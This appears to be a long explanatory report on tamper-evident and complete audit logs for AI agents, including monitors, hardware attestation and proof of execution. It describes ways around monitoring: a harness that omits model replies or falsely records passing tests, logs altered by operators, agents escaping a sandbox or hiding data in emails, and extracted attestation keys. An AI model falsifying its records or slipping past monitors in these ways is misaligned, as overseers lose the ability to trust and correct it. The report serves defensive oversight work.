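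The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published in 2013 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that the system uses Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach described. Websites identify themselves to browsers with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. A careless or hacked authority might give an impostor a certificate for a bank's website. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can find the false one. By 2019, Google's Chrome browser was refusing certain kinds of certificate unless they appeared in a known log.

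A log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen such a timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence against the log. The furniture maker could likewise give the merchant a signed promise that the payment is in its log.

Certificate Transparency works partly because the logs are public and many people have a reason to check them. A bank, for example, wants to find false certificates issued in its name. The furniture maker's log is private, and the merchant cares about only a few of its entries, so the company would have to arrange most of the auditing itself.

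### Logs for agents

Developers have recently begun to apply these methods to agents, and several have submitted record formats to the IETF as drafts. For example, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies records linked by SHA-256 hashes, with optional signatures. Another draft, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing such records is new.

Halo-record is a Python package of about 5,300 lines that records each of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data accesses and approvals. A developer adds it to the agent with one line of code. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original arguments. This protects long documents better than short values, because someone who has the hash of a payment request may be able to recover the amount by hashing every plausible one. The recorder runs in the agent's own process, so an agent with a shell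 could tamper with it, as it could with a hook in the harness. Kuan told Help Net Security that most of the early users were engineers and security researchers trying the package.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record more about each action: what the model requested, which rules the monitor applied, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had read, which code it was running and who had delegated the task. They encrypt each event under its own key, so the company could show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 lines, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

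*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own computers. Zhang's software, PunkGo, keeps such a record in a Merkle tree. Zhang calls PunkGo a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary program. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks each action against the agent's permissions and adds it to the log. In one test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five stored events, and the altered event then failed its inclusion proof.

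PunkGo doesn't protect against someone with full administrative control of the computer, who can stop the program and rebuild the tree. It also has no witness yet, though it can export signed checkpoints for one. It doesn't log the actions it rejects. If the furniture maker used it, a blocked request to pay €48,000 to a stranger would leave no entry, even though that is the request the company would most want to investigate. Zhang suggests logging rejections as an option.

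These are the reported costs:

| Tool | Structure | Time to record | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chain, Merkle tree and blockchain checkpoints | 48 microseconds (median), compared with 20 for a plain log | 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 |
| Zhang (PunkGo) | Merkle tree | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds (median), including permission checks | 448-byte inclusion proof at 10,000 entries |
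| AuditWeave | Chain | About 22 microseconds | Not given |

The times come from different machines and cover different work, so they don't show which tool is fastest. Also, most of the events Bindschaedler and colleagues timed were synthetic. But all three tools take far less time than a typical model call, which lasts tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The records also take up little space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 512 bytes per event, a run with a thousand events produces about half a megabyte. A million such runs per day, more than the furniture maker will ever need, would produce half a terabyte.

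PunkGo slows down as its log grows because it loads every stored hash before it builds a proof. This took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000. Loading every hash is a flaw in the implementation, since a Merkle tree doesn't require it.

### What a valid log establishes

Suppose the merchant has the payment entry, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint from the accountant. If the hash function is sound and the accountant is honest, the merchant can establish that:

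- Nobody has changed the entry since the accountant received the checkpoint.
- The entry existed by then. The time written in the entry is only the recorder's claim.
- The entry has a definite place in the log. This is the order in which the recorder wrote the entries, and simultaneous events may have happened in a different order.
- Today's log still contains everything that the checkpoint covered, if the company also supplies a consistency proof.
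- Someone with access to the recorder's private key signed the entry, if it carries a valid signature.

The same evidence doesn't establish that:

- The log contains every event. The recorder may never have written some of them down.
- The entry is true. When an agent runs a command under PunkGo, the agent itself reports the result, and PunkGo doesn't check it. Likewise, an entry that the monitor released €4,800 doesn't show that the bank accepted the payment, which is what the merchant wants to know.
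- Entries added since the last checkpoint are unaltered.
- A particular person or cause was behind the action. A signature identifies a key, and a thief may have used it.
- The action was permitted.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise warns that hashing does not by itself prove authorship, authorisation, truthfulness or correctness. Authorisation is the easiest of these to misjudge, because a log entry may contain the word "permitted". That word records the monitor's verdict, which could be wrong if the monitor was corrupt.

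The company can make the verdict checkable by recording the monitor's inputs: the request, the policy version, the supplier register at that moment and the earlier payments on the same order. An auditor can then reapply the rules. If the account was in the register and the amount was still outstanding, the policy permitted the payment, assuming those records are true. This works for fixed rules but less well for a language model acting as judge, which may give a different answer the second time.

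Even then, the auditor learns about a forbidden payment only after the money is gone. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to selected actions before they take effect, to show that they satisfy a formal specification. The furniture maker would still need its monitor to check the proof and refuse any action without a valid one.

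## How can anyone tell that a log is complete?

Suppose the furniture maker tells its insurer that in January its agent paid only accounts in the supplier register. The company's log contains 40 payments, all to registered accounts, and its valid hashes and signatures show integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries. But the claim also depends on completeness, meaning that every event that should be in the log is there. If the agent made a 41st payment, to an unregistered account, and the recorder missed it, the log would look the same.

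### Why the company's own log is not enough

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that cryptography can't solve this problem while all the evidence comes from the party under audit. That party is the agent together with the team that runs it. The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
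- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.

An auditor applies a rule to the records and returns one of three verdicts on the claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Let *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> be two possible histories of January, and let *R*(*w*) be the records that the rule reads in history *w*. Suppose the claim is true in *w*<sub>1</sub> and false in *w*<sub>2</sub>, but

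*R*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) = *R*(*w*<sub>2</sub>).

The rule reads the same records in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*<sub>2</sub> and "contradicted" wrong in *w*<sub>1</sub>, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

For the insurer, *w*<sub>1</sub> is the history in which the agent made 40 payments. In *w*<sub>2</sub> it also paid the stranger, and the recorder left that payment out. The hash chain, the signatures and the outside accountant's checkpoints cover the same 40 entries in both histories. The argument works for any log the company could hand over, because there could always be one more violation that nobody recorded. A sound rule that uses only the company's own records can therefore never return "supported".

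This result is stronger because it assumes that the company never invents entries. Even if everything in the log is true, the log can't support the claim.

Showing that the claim is false is much easier, because one authentic entry for a payment to an account outside the register refutes it, however many other entries are missing. The auditor does have to trust that the entry wasn't invented. Companies rarely fabricate evidence against themselves, but a faulty recorder could produce a false entry, and so could a clerk who wants to get a colleague into trouble.

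A violation is harder to prove when a required step is missing, such as the approval for a payment. The auditor then needs a complete record of approvals, because the approval might be in a part that was lost.

### One claim about email, three records

Zhao works through an example using constructed records rather than a running agent. A firm's document agent summarises files and sends documents to outsiders by email, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this claim as worded. Zhao requires a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

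The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under this policy, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email is sent. The firm's authorisation server issues the approval as a signed permission, called a grant. A person can approve several documents for the same recipient with one grant.

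Three systems keep the relevant records:

- The agent's log lists the emails it sent and the grants it relied on.
- The authorisation server's log lists the grants and who approved them.
- The mail gateway's log lists every delivery. All external email must pass the gateway, which computes a hash of each attachment itself.

The table shows how the verdict depends on which records exist and whether they agree.

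| Evidence | Verdict on the email | Verdict on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | None | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record emails |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came before delivery | Met the policy | Undecidable until the auditor has matched every other email |
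| Email tx-23: the gateway delivered it after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant | Violated the policy | Contradicted |
| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Undecidable, if no other email contradicts it |
| A fourth email in the gateway's log that is missing from the agent's valid, signed log | Undecidable | Undecidable, if no other email contradicts it |

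The confirmation in the chat window doesn't establish that tx-23 was approved. The agent's own interface recorded it, and it shows only that someone using a particular account confirmed something. Zhao proves that an approval recorded only by the audited party can't support a claim, by the same argument as for omitted actions. The independent records could be identical even if nobody had given the approval.

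No surviving record contains a grant for either tx-23 or tx-31. The server's log is complete for tx-23, so there was no grant. For tx-31, an hour of the log is lost and may have included a grant, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

The fourth email corresponds to the furniture maker's 41st payment. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. Or a person may have used the agent's email account, in which case the log isn't missing anything. The firm could have settled this by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

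None of these situations supports the March claim. That would require the gateway's log to be complete for the month, and the auditor to find a valid grant for each email the agent sent with an attachment.

All three records also belong to the same firm. The agent's team doesn't control the server or the gateway, which is enough if the firm's own management is checking the log. A customer who suspects the whole firm would need a record from outside it, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

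### A harness that leaves things out

Zhao's proof shows that a hash chain can fail to detect omissions, but not whether a second record would catch them in practice. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao cites. They added a hash chain to the record that aider, an open-source harness, keeps about itself, then modified aider to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never produced, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and they all passed.

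The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, as expected, because it covers whatever the harness writes. But a second record, which the researchers call a ledger, exposed all 28 falsehoods. A process outside the harness wrote the ledger, recording everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs the agent ran and the files it changed.

Software compared the two records in both directions. If *L* is the set of messages in the ledger and *R* is the set in the harness's record, then

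omissions = *L* − *R*

additions = *R* − *L*

A message that the harness has rewritten counts as an addition, because the ledger doesn't contain the new text.

These 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false and aider's records were short. For a harder test, they altered one item in each of 115 records from five harnesses, using runs that hadn't informed their rules. The comparison found 109 of the alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions. But the check for additions wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, even with the exemptions defined beforehand, because some harnesses legitimately record text that never reaches the model. After reading the records, the researchers added exemptions that reduced the false flags to one.

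They therefore fixed all the rules in advance and reran three of the harnesses with another company's model. This time the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for additions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. This test is the most convincing, though its tasks were small and lasted at most seven minutes.

The comparison also exposed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked again, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 37 of the 412 tool calls were missing from its records. This behavior and one other known cause accounted for 35 of them. SWE-agent had rejected most of the missing calls, so they never took effect, but investigators often want to see rejected requests. Nothing in the records showed that any calls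 were missing.

Reading a log carefully is not enough to tell whether it is complete. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether records from aider were faithful accounts of the runs, and neither could tell which records had something missing. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with an omission as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 8 of the 14 records with an omission and 11 of 14 honest ones.

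Few companies could run such a comparison today. Dai and colleagues used a language model to inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second model, from another company, reached the same conclusion.

### Comparing the log with a second record

The furniture maker already has a second record of its payments, the bank statement. The insurer can check that the log is complete by looking for each payment on the statement in the log. It can also check that the logged payments happened by looking for each one on the statement. Checking only a sample from the log would never reveal the payment to the stranger, because the log omits it. The insurer should get the statement directly from the bank, since the company could edit a copy.

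The comparison works only if every relevant action must reach the second record. A bank statement doesn't show emails or payments from an account at another bank. The two records also need a shared reference for each action. If the bookkeeper and the agent use the same bank login, the insurer faces the same problem as with the fourth email, so the agent should have its own login.

Each payment on the statement must match a different entry in the log. Otherwise, if the agent paid the timber merchant €4,800 twice and logged only one payment, that entry could match both. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave a language model their rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine passage succeeded because the rules checked only whether the ledger contained the passage. A stricter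 version generally lets each passage in the ledger match only one in the record. It caught all 50 attempts in a second round, including 19 that repeated genuine text, but also raised two more false alarms.

Anyone who can write to both records can make them match. In the tests with fixed rules, the harness could not write to the ledger and could contact only the program that recorded its model traffic. The operator could still have rewritten the ledger, so Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

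The second record must also be made at a point where the falsehood would show. A harness could change a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so that the record and the model traffic both contain the false result. Dai and colleagues built such a harness. It had a failed result to change in 11 of 14 runs, and in all 11 the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure, revealed the change.

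### Numbering the actions

Businesses have long numbered their cheques and invoices so that a missing one leaves a gap. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose the same for agents. They place recorders at five points an agent has to pass to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation of work. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel, chains and signs the entries, and continuously publishes Merkle roots.

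If the log contains payments numbered 41, 42 and 44, an auditor knows that payment 43 is missing without knowing anything else about it. More generally, if the numbers start at 1 and the highest is *n*, the log should contain *n* different numbers. Software can raise an alarm as soon as payment 44 arrives, perhaps in time to recover the money.

Entries missing from the end of a log leave no gap in the numbering until another entry follows. If the stranger's payment was the agent's last in January and its entry was missing, the log would stop one number earlier. The recorder could reveal the omission by adding an entry at fixed times, even when nothing has happened, as long as someone outside expects those entries.

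A corrupt recorder is a more serious problem, because it can let a payment through without numbering it and give number 43 to the next payment. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can defeat such a recorder within one organisation. Only a conflict with another organisation's records can expose it. They therefore allow investigators to blame a named party only if independent recorders in different organisations support the finding.

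The bank could provide this outside check with little work if it accepted an order from the agent's login only when the order carried the next number in sequence. The insurer could then ask the bank for the latest number instead of the whole statement. If the bank answered 41 and the log contained 40 payments, one would be missing from the log. An intruder who used the agent's login to bypass the monitor would use up the next number, so the bank would reject the monitor's next order and the company would notice.

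An investigator can't use numbers to learn about channels that have no recorder. Sardianos and colleagues ask the company to publish, before the agent starts work, a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not record. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that has disappeared from evidence the company never arranged to collect. Their proposal is an architecture rather than a working system, and they have not measured the overhead of recording at five points.

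### Receipts from the service that acted

The services an agent uses can also sign receipts for what they received. *Notarized Agents* specifies a protocol for this called Sello, for owners who don't trust whoever runs their agent. Suppose the furniture maker pays a hosting company to run the invoice agent and wants a record that the host can't falsify.

The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed file that gives it permission to use the bank. The token also contains the furniture maker's public encryption key. Neither the agent nor the host can substitute another key, because that would invalidate the signature on the token. When the agent asks the bank to pay the timber merchant €4,800, the protocol works as follows:

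1. The bank checks the token and then makes or refuses the payment.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the result.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the furniture maker's public key, so that nobody else can read it.
4. It attaches a hash of the token, signs everything with its own key, and submits it to a public Merkle log.

The furniture maker can compute the same hash from its copy of the token and ask the log for every receipt that contains it. For each one, it checks the inclusion proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents. It then knows that the bank processed a payment request and whether the payment succeeded. To confirm the amount, it must get the request itself, perhaps from the host's log, and check that the request's hash matches. The bank could also put the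 amount in an optional field of the receipt.

Receipts require little computation. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time needed to submit a receipt to a real public log. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes.

If the bank doesn't take part, the furniture maker can't tell a payment without a receipt from no payment. *Notarized Agents* reports that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they had no reason to. Regulators could require receipts, or payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without them. But the services that matter most in an attack would probably still not take part. For example, an attacker won't sign a receipt when a hidden instruction makes the agent upload the customer list to the attacker's server.

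A bank that colludes with the host could leave out a receipt or sign a false one. The protocol can't detect this from the bank's receipts alone, and assumes that at least one service the agent uses is honest. If the merchant's own bank also issued receipts, the furniture maker could look for a matching one, but this is only a plausibility check. A thief who steals the bank's signing key can also forge receipts. After the bank revokes the key, owners reject any receipt logged after the revocation, even if the receipt has an earlier timestamp, but they would still accept forgeries logged before then.

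The public log also has to return every receipt. If it holds twenty for the furniture maker's token and returns ten, all ten will pass every check. The furniture maker could download the whole log and search it, or ask services to submit each receipt to several independent logs. The log's operator could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, which would at least be evidence against the operator if another receipt turned up. The first version of Sello doesn't guarantee any of this, so its receipts can show that particular actions happened but not that there were no others.

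### Complete over which actions?

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its audit records as "complete by construction" because the system writes one for every decision. This can work for decisions. If the furniture maker's monitor writes an entry before it releases a payment, and blocks the payment when it can't write the entry, every payment it releases will be in the log. A crash between the two steps may leave an entry for a payment that never went out, but the bank statement will show that.

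However, an action that bypasses the monitor produces no decision and no log entry. The log can therefore be complete only for channels with complete mediation, where no action takes effect without passing through the monitor. If the bank accepts orders only with the monitor's signature, the company has a good case that its payment log is complete, but it has no such case for email if the agent can also reach a mail server directly.

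The company could also easily overlook the model as a channel. Everything the agent reads goes to the model's provider, and a monitor that checks only payments and emails won't record it. A recorder between the harness and the model, like the one Dai and colleagues used, would record it. But even a complete record of messages may not reveal what they conveyed if the agent has hidden the customer list in the wording of an ordinary email.

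The furniture maker should therefore tell its insurer which channels its claim covers. The bank's records can support a claim that the log includes every payment from the agent's bank login in January. The furniture maker can't support the broader claim that the log includes every action the agent took because, as Zhao points out, no record can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

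## Can hardware attestation replace trust in the operator?

The insurer can use the bank's records to confirm that the furniture maker's log includes every payment from the agent's login, but not that the monitor checked each payment first. The furniture maker might have shown the insurer a sound monitor and policy in December, then run something else in January.

The insurer couldn't tell, because whoever administers a machine controls the software on it. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the project page of an open-source monitor called cMCP, lists what an administrator or intruder could do to an ordinary monitor. They could swap the approved policy for another undetected, because the check for swaps runs on an operating system they control. They could change a refusal to an approval in the monitor's memory. With the signing key, they could then write a valid log that shows none of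 this.

Hardware attestation offers the insurer evidence from the processor instead of the company.

### From measurement to credential

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so the administrator can't read or change the software inside, but can still shut it down. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way. Running the monitor in a TEE protects it from the host, which is the reverse of using an ordinary virtual machine to protect the host from an agent.

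The processor can also sign a report of which software it loaded into the TEE. Checking such a report from a distance is called remote attestation. Suppose the bank will give the agent's payment credential only to a monitor that the insurer has approved. The insurer builds the monitor from source code it has inspected and gives the bank the resulting hash, *m*\*. The exchange then runs as follows:

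1. The company starts the monitor in a TEE. The processor hashes the software it loads, which gives the measurement *m*. The monitor creates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
2. The bank sends a challenge *n*, a random number it has never used before.
3. The processor returns *m*, *n* and the monitor's public key *pk*, signed with a key that is rooted in the chip:

   report = Sign<sub>chip</sub>(*m*, *n*, *pk*)

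4. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks that the maker hasn't revoked the key, and checks that the report contains *n*.
5. The bank compares *m* with *m*\*.
6. If they match, the bank encrypts the credential with *pk* and sends it. Only the monitor can decrypt it.

Without the challenge, the company could send a report it had saved in December. If the report didn't include *pk*, the company could run the approved monitor on one machine, forward that machine's report, and collect the credential on another.

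Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a working version of this exchange. OPAQUE, a company that sells software for running AI in TEEs, designed the exchange to protect a model's weights. A key broker releases the decryption key only if the customer's machine passes the checks. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, and that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds matter because the insurer can't calculate *m*\* if the same source code gives a different program each time. But OPAQUE's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so a company that passes all 91 of its tests has tested only the logic, not its own hardware.

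An attestation report shows that the approved monitor is running somewhere, but the company could also be running a second agent without a monitor. If only the approved monitor can obtain the credential, the second agent can't make payments through the first agent's login.

### TRACE

An attestation report identifies the monitor but doesn't record what the monitor did. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a draft format that combines the monitor's identity with a record of its actions. OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, introduced it in June 2026. In August the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over governance of the specification.

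PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for a payments agent. The whole record is a single signed document in EAT, an internet standard for attestation claims. Most of its parts come from other existing standards:

| Part of the record | Contents | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which agent the record concerns | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, version and a hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX |
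| Runtime | Type of chip and measurement | RATS / EAT |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the monitor enforced them | None listed |
| Data class | How sensitive the data was | None listed |
| Tool transcript | Number of tool calls and a hash of the transcript | MCP or A2A |
| Build provenance | Who built the software and how | SLSA |
| Appraisal | The verdict of whoever checked the hardware evidence | EAR |
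| Transparency | A link to the record's entry in a public log | SCITT |

The insurer shouldn't trust every field equally. The sample contains a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the furniture maker's chip can't measure those weights, so the field contains only what someone entered.

The policy field also matters, because cMCP, which produces TRACE records, has an "advisory" mode that logs a refusal but lets the call proceed. The example configuration for new users selects this mode, although the default is to enforce the policy. cMCP can also run without a TEE, and its automatic setting falls back to ordinary software when it finds no suitable hardware. The insurer has to check both fields, because a validly signed record could come from a monitor that blocked nothing or from a machine that the administrator fully controlled.

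The supplier register is harder to attest. cMCP measures the policy before starting and, by default, needs a restart to load a new one. If the register were part of the policy, every new supplier would change the hash and force a restart. Keeping the register separate would avoid this, but the policy hash would then stay the same even if someone added a thief to the register. The company could have the monitor record a hash of the register with each verdict, so that the insurer could at least identify which version the monitor used.

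In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) explains that the records currently cover only the monitor: which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call, and which policy was loaded. They don't yet cover the software that carries out the calls, so the insurer would still need the bank to confirm each payment.

Most of TRACE's backers sell something it makes more useful. AMD and Intel make the processors, Microsoft rents out machines that contain them, and OPAQUE sells a platform built on the technology. According to OPAQUE (2026), the company launched a new version on the day TRACE appeared, at a conference the company had founded. Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, proposes that the format stay open while a commercial authority vouches for the records, as certificate authorities do for websites. He concedes that this could concentrate power again, and that a format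 tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer. These interests don't make the format unsound, but a buyer should want reviews from people who don't sell products that benefit from it.

TRACE is still at an early stage. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software in ten weeks but named no company that relies on the records. The foundation also said that CoSAI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine corrected its article after learning that the Linux Foundation's and OPAQUE's statements no longer mentioned CoSAI.

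### Binding a run to its authorisation

A TEE can run the approved software and still carry out a series of actions that nobody authorised. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to make authorisation checkable for a whole run. Their record binds three things:

- The contract *C* names whom the agent acts for, which actions it may take, which version of the policy applies, and for how long.
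- The event stream *T* contains the signed requests, verdicts and effects, linked by hashes.
- The replay context *R* contains the versions of the model, policy and tools, along with the inputs the agent received, so that someone can rerun the events.

A checker accepts the record only if it is well formed (WF) and meets five conditions:

PoE(*C*, *T*, *R*) = 1 ⟺ WF ∧ *I*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *I*<sub>2</sub> ∧ *I*<sub>3</sub> ∧ *I*<sub>4</sub> ∧ *I*<sub>5a</sub>

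The run must start from a contract that is still in force (*I*<sub>1</sub>). Before each effect, the monitor must have issued an approval that covers the action (*I*<sub>2</sub>), and nothing may take effect on a branch the monitor has refused (*I*<sub>3</sub>). The hashes and signatures must be valid (*I*<sub>4</sub>), and the recorded inputs and versions must match their hashes (*I*<sub>5a</sub>). If the monitor refuses the €48,000 payment and the event stream then shows that the money was sent on the same branch, *I*<sub>3</sub> fails.

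But the payment might be missing from the event stream. Rhodes and Kang include this in their security bound. Leaving aside a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the chance that the checker accepts a run that violates the guarantees is at most

ε<sub>tc</sub> + ε<sub>dep</sub> + ε<sub>clock</sub>.

The first term is the chance that an effect goes unrecorded. The others cover undeclared inputs and a recorder whose clock runs backwards. Cryptography can't reduce these terms. To reduce the first, Rhodes and Kang give the credentials to a single component, which must get the recorder's acknowledgement before it changes anything.

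In a prototype on one machine, the checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66 percent of the time of the simplest task but only 4.4 percent of the time of a batch of 50 parallel tasks. In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, the checker rejected every record the researchers had tampered with. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company AlphaBitCore, point out that their rules guarantee this result, so it shows only that the mechanism works.

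Proof of Execution doesn't by itself solve the insurer's problem, because an operator that holds the signing keys of the monitor and the recorder can sign a false history. The bound assumes that nobody has compromised those keys. Running both components in a TEE could prevent the operator from reading the keys. Attestation would then identify the software that signed the record, and the record would show what that software authorised.

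### Proofs without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. If the company gave the insurer hashes of its policy, supplier register and approved orders, it could prove with each payment that the account is in that register and that the amount is no more than the sum outstanding. The insurer would learn nothing about the suppliers or their prices, and wouldn't have to trust a chip maker.

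The proof wouldn't show that the register was correct. A proof for one payment also wouldn't show that every payment had one, unless the bank refused orders without proofs. Rhodes and Kang similarly describe the limits of zkVMs, general-purpose systems for proving that a program ran correctly. A zkVM can prove what a policy program computed, but not that the action went through that program or what effect the action had.

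The other obstacle is that producing a proof generally takes thousands of times more computation than running the program, and often far more, although checking the proof is quick. A company might accept this for a lookup and a comparison, but it would be impractical for a large language model judging every request. Rhodes and Kang leave a zero-knowledge version of their certificate to future work, so they give no figure for the computation it would need.

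### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct. If the approved monitor sometimes reads €48,000 as €4,800, every attested copy will do the same. Attestation therefore makes Anderson's demand for a small, analysable monitor more important. SEV-SNP and TDX make that demand harder to meet because they protect whole virtual machines, so the measured software usually includes an operating system.

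A match also doesn't show that the policy is wise. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) notes that TRACE evidence doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or legal. OPAQUE cited the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a reason to adopt TRACE, arguing that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, but the agents got out through a shared service that was part of the setup. Attestation would have confirmed that the sandbox was running the intended software, which had that weakness.

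The match also applies only to the moment the monitor was loaded. An attacker who exploits a bug in the monitor an hour later can change its behaviour without changing *m*. cMCP accepts an attestation for 24 hours by default, and even a new report may only repeat the measurement from start-up. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes attestation during operation as "largely undefined". MITRE's draft specification, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), tries to define it by calling for separate evidence about the stored program, the running kernel and the running processes.

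Finally, the company may run another copy of the agent outside the TEE. Controlling the bank credential stops that copy from using the agent's bank login, but not from emailing the customer list through an ordinary mail server. For each kind of action, the insurer has to check whether something outside the company rejects requests that don't come from the attested monitor.

### The chip maker and the person beside the machine

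With attestation, much of what the insurer believes depends on the chip maker, which certifies the keys that sign the reports and writes the firmware beneath the TEE. If the maker certified a false key, or if a thief obtained a genuine one, someone could sign a report for software that no chip had loaded. The bank couldn't detect this from the report. According to Help Net Security, a valid signature looks the same whether the chip made it or an attacker did with an extracted key. Revoking the key helps only after somebody discovers the theft.

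Siddique reports that researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from fully patched SEV-SNP and TDX systems, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Two other attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke protections on older Intel and AMD servers. All three require physical access to a machine. Intel and AMD have responded that they didn't design these features to withstand physical attacks, so customers can't expect a software update to fix the problem.

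This exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a machine in a guarded data centre and worries about a dishonest administrator elsewhere. It is much less reasonable for the insurer if the server is in the furniture maker's office, because the party the insurer distrusts then has the machine. The furniture maker could extract a key from a spare server and use it to sign reports about a monitor that doesn't exist. The bank could accept only reports from chips that a cloud provider confirms are in its data centre, but it would then depend on the provider's guards and records, and on the provider not colluding with the furniture maker.

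Remote attacks are also a concern. Mboizi reports that TRACE's documentation excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing or memory use.

### Whom the insurer must trust, before and after

The table applies when the attested monitor runs in a cloud provider's data centre and the bank releases the agent's payment credential only to that monitor.

| Party | Ordinary monitor | Attested monitor |
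|---|---|---|
| The company's administrators | Trusted not to alter the monitor, its policy or its log | Can stop the monitor, but can't alter it unless they find a flaw |
| The cloud provider's administrators | Trusted, because they control the host | Not trusted with the monitor's contents if they work remotely |
| People with physical access to the machine | Trusted | Still trusted |
| The chip maker | Trusted to make a processor that works | Also trusted to protect and certify keys, fix firmware and revoke stolen keys |
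| Those who write and review the monitor | Trusted | Still trusted |
| Those who write the policy and keep the supplier register | Trusted | Still trusted |
| Whoever checks the attestation | Not needed | Trusted to use the right expected value and reject a mismatch |
| The bank | Trusted to report payments accurately | Also trusted to withhold the credential from any other software |

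## Does a closed deployment need verifiable logs as well as a monitor?

The insurer needs evidence because it doesn't run the furniture maker's systems. A company that answers only to itself might need less evidence. Suppose the invoice agent now works entirely inside the company. It reads bills from a shared folder and queues payments in the accounting system, which sends the day's payments to the bank each evening. The monitor checks every request to the accounting system. In this closed deployment, the company has what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach over the whole", so it can stop any agent and read any record without asking anyone.

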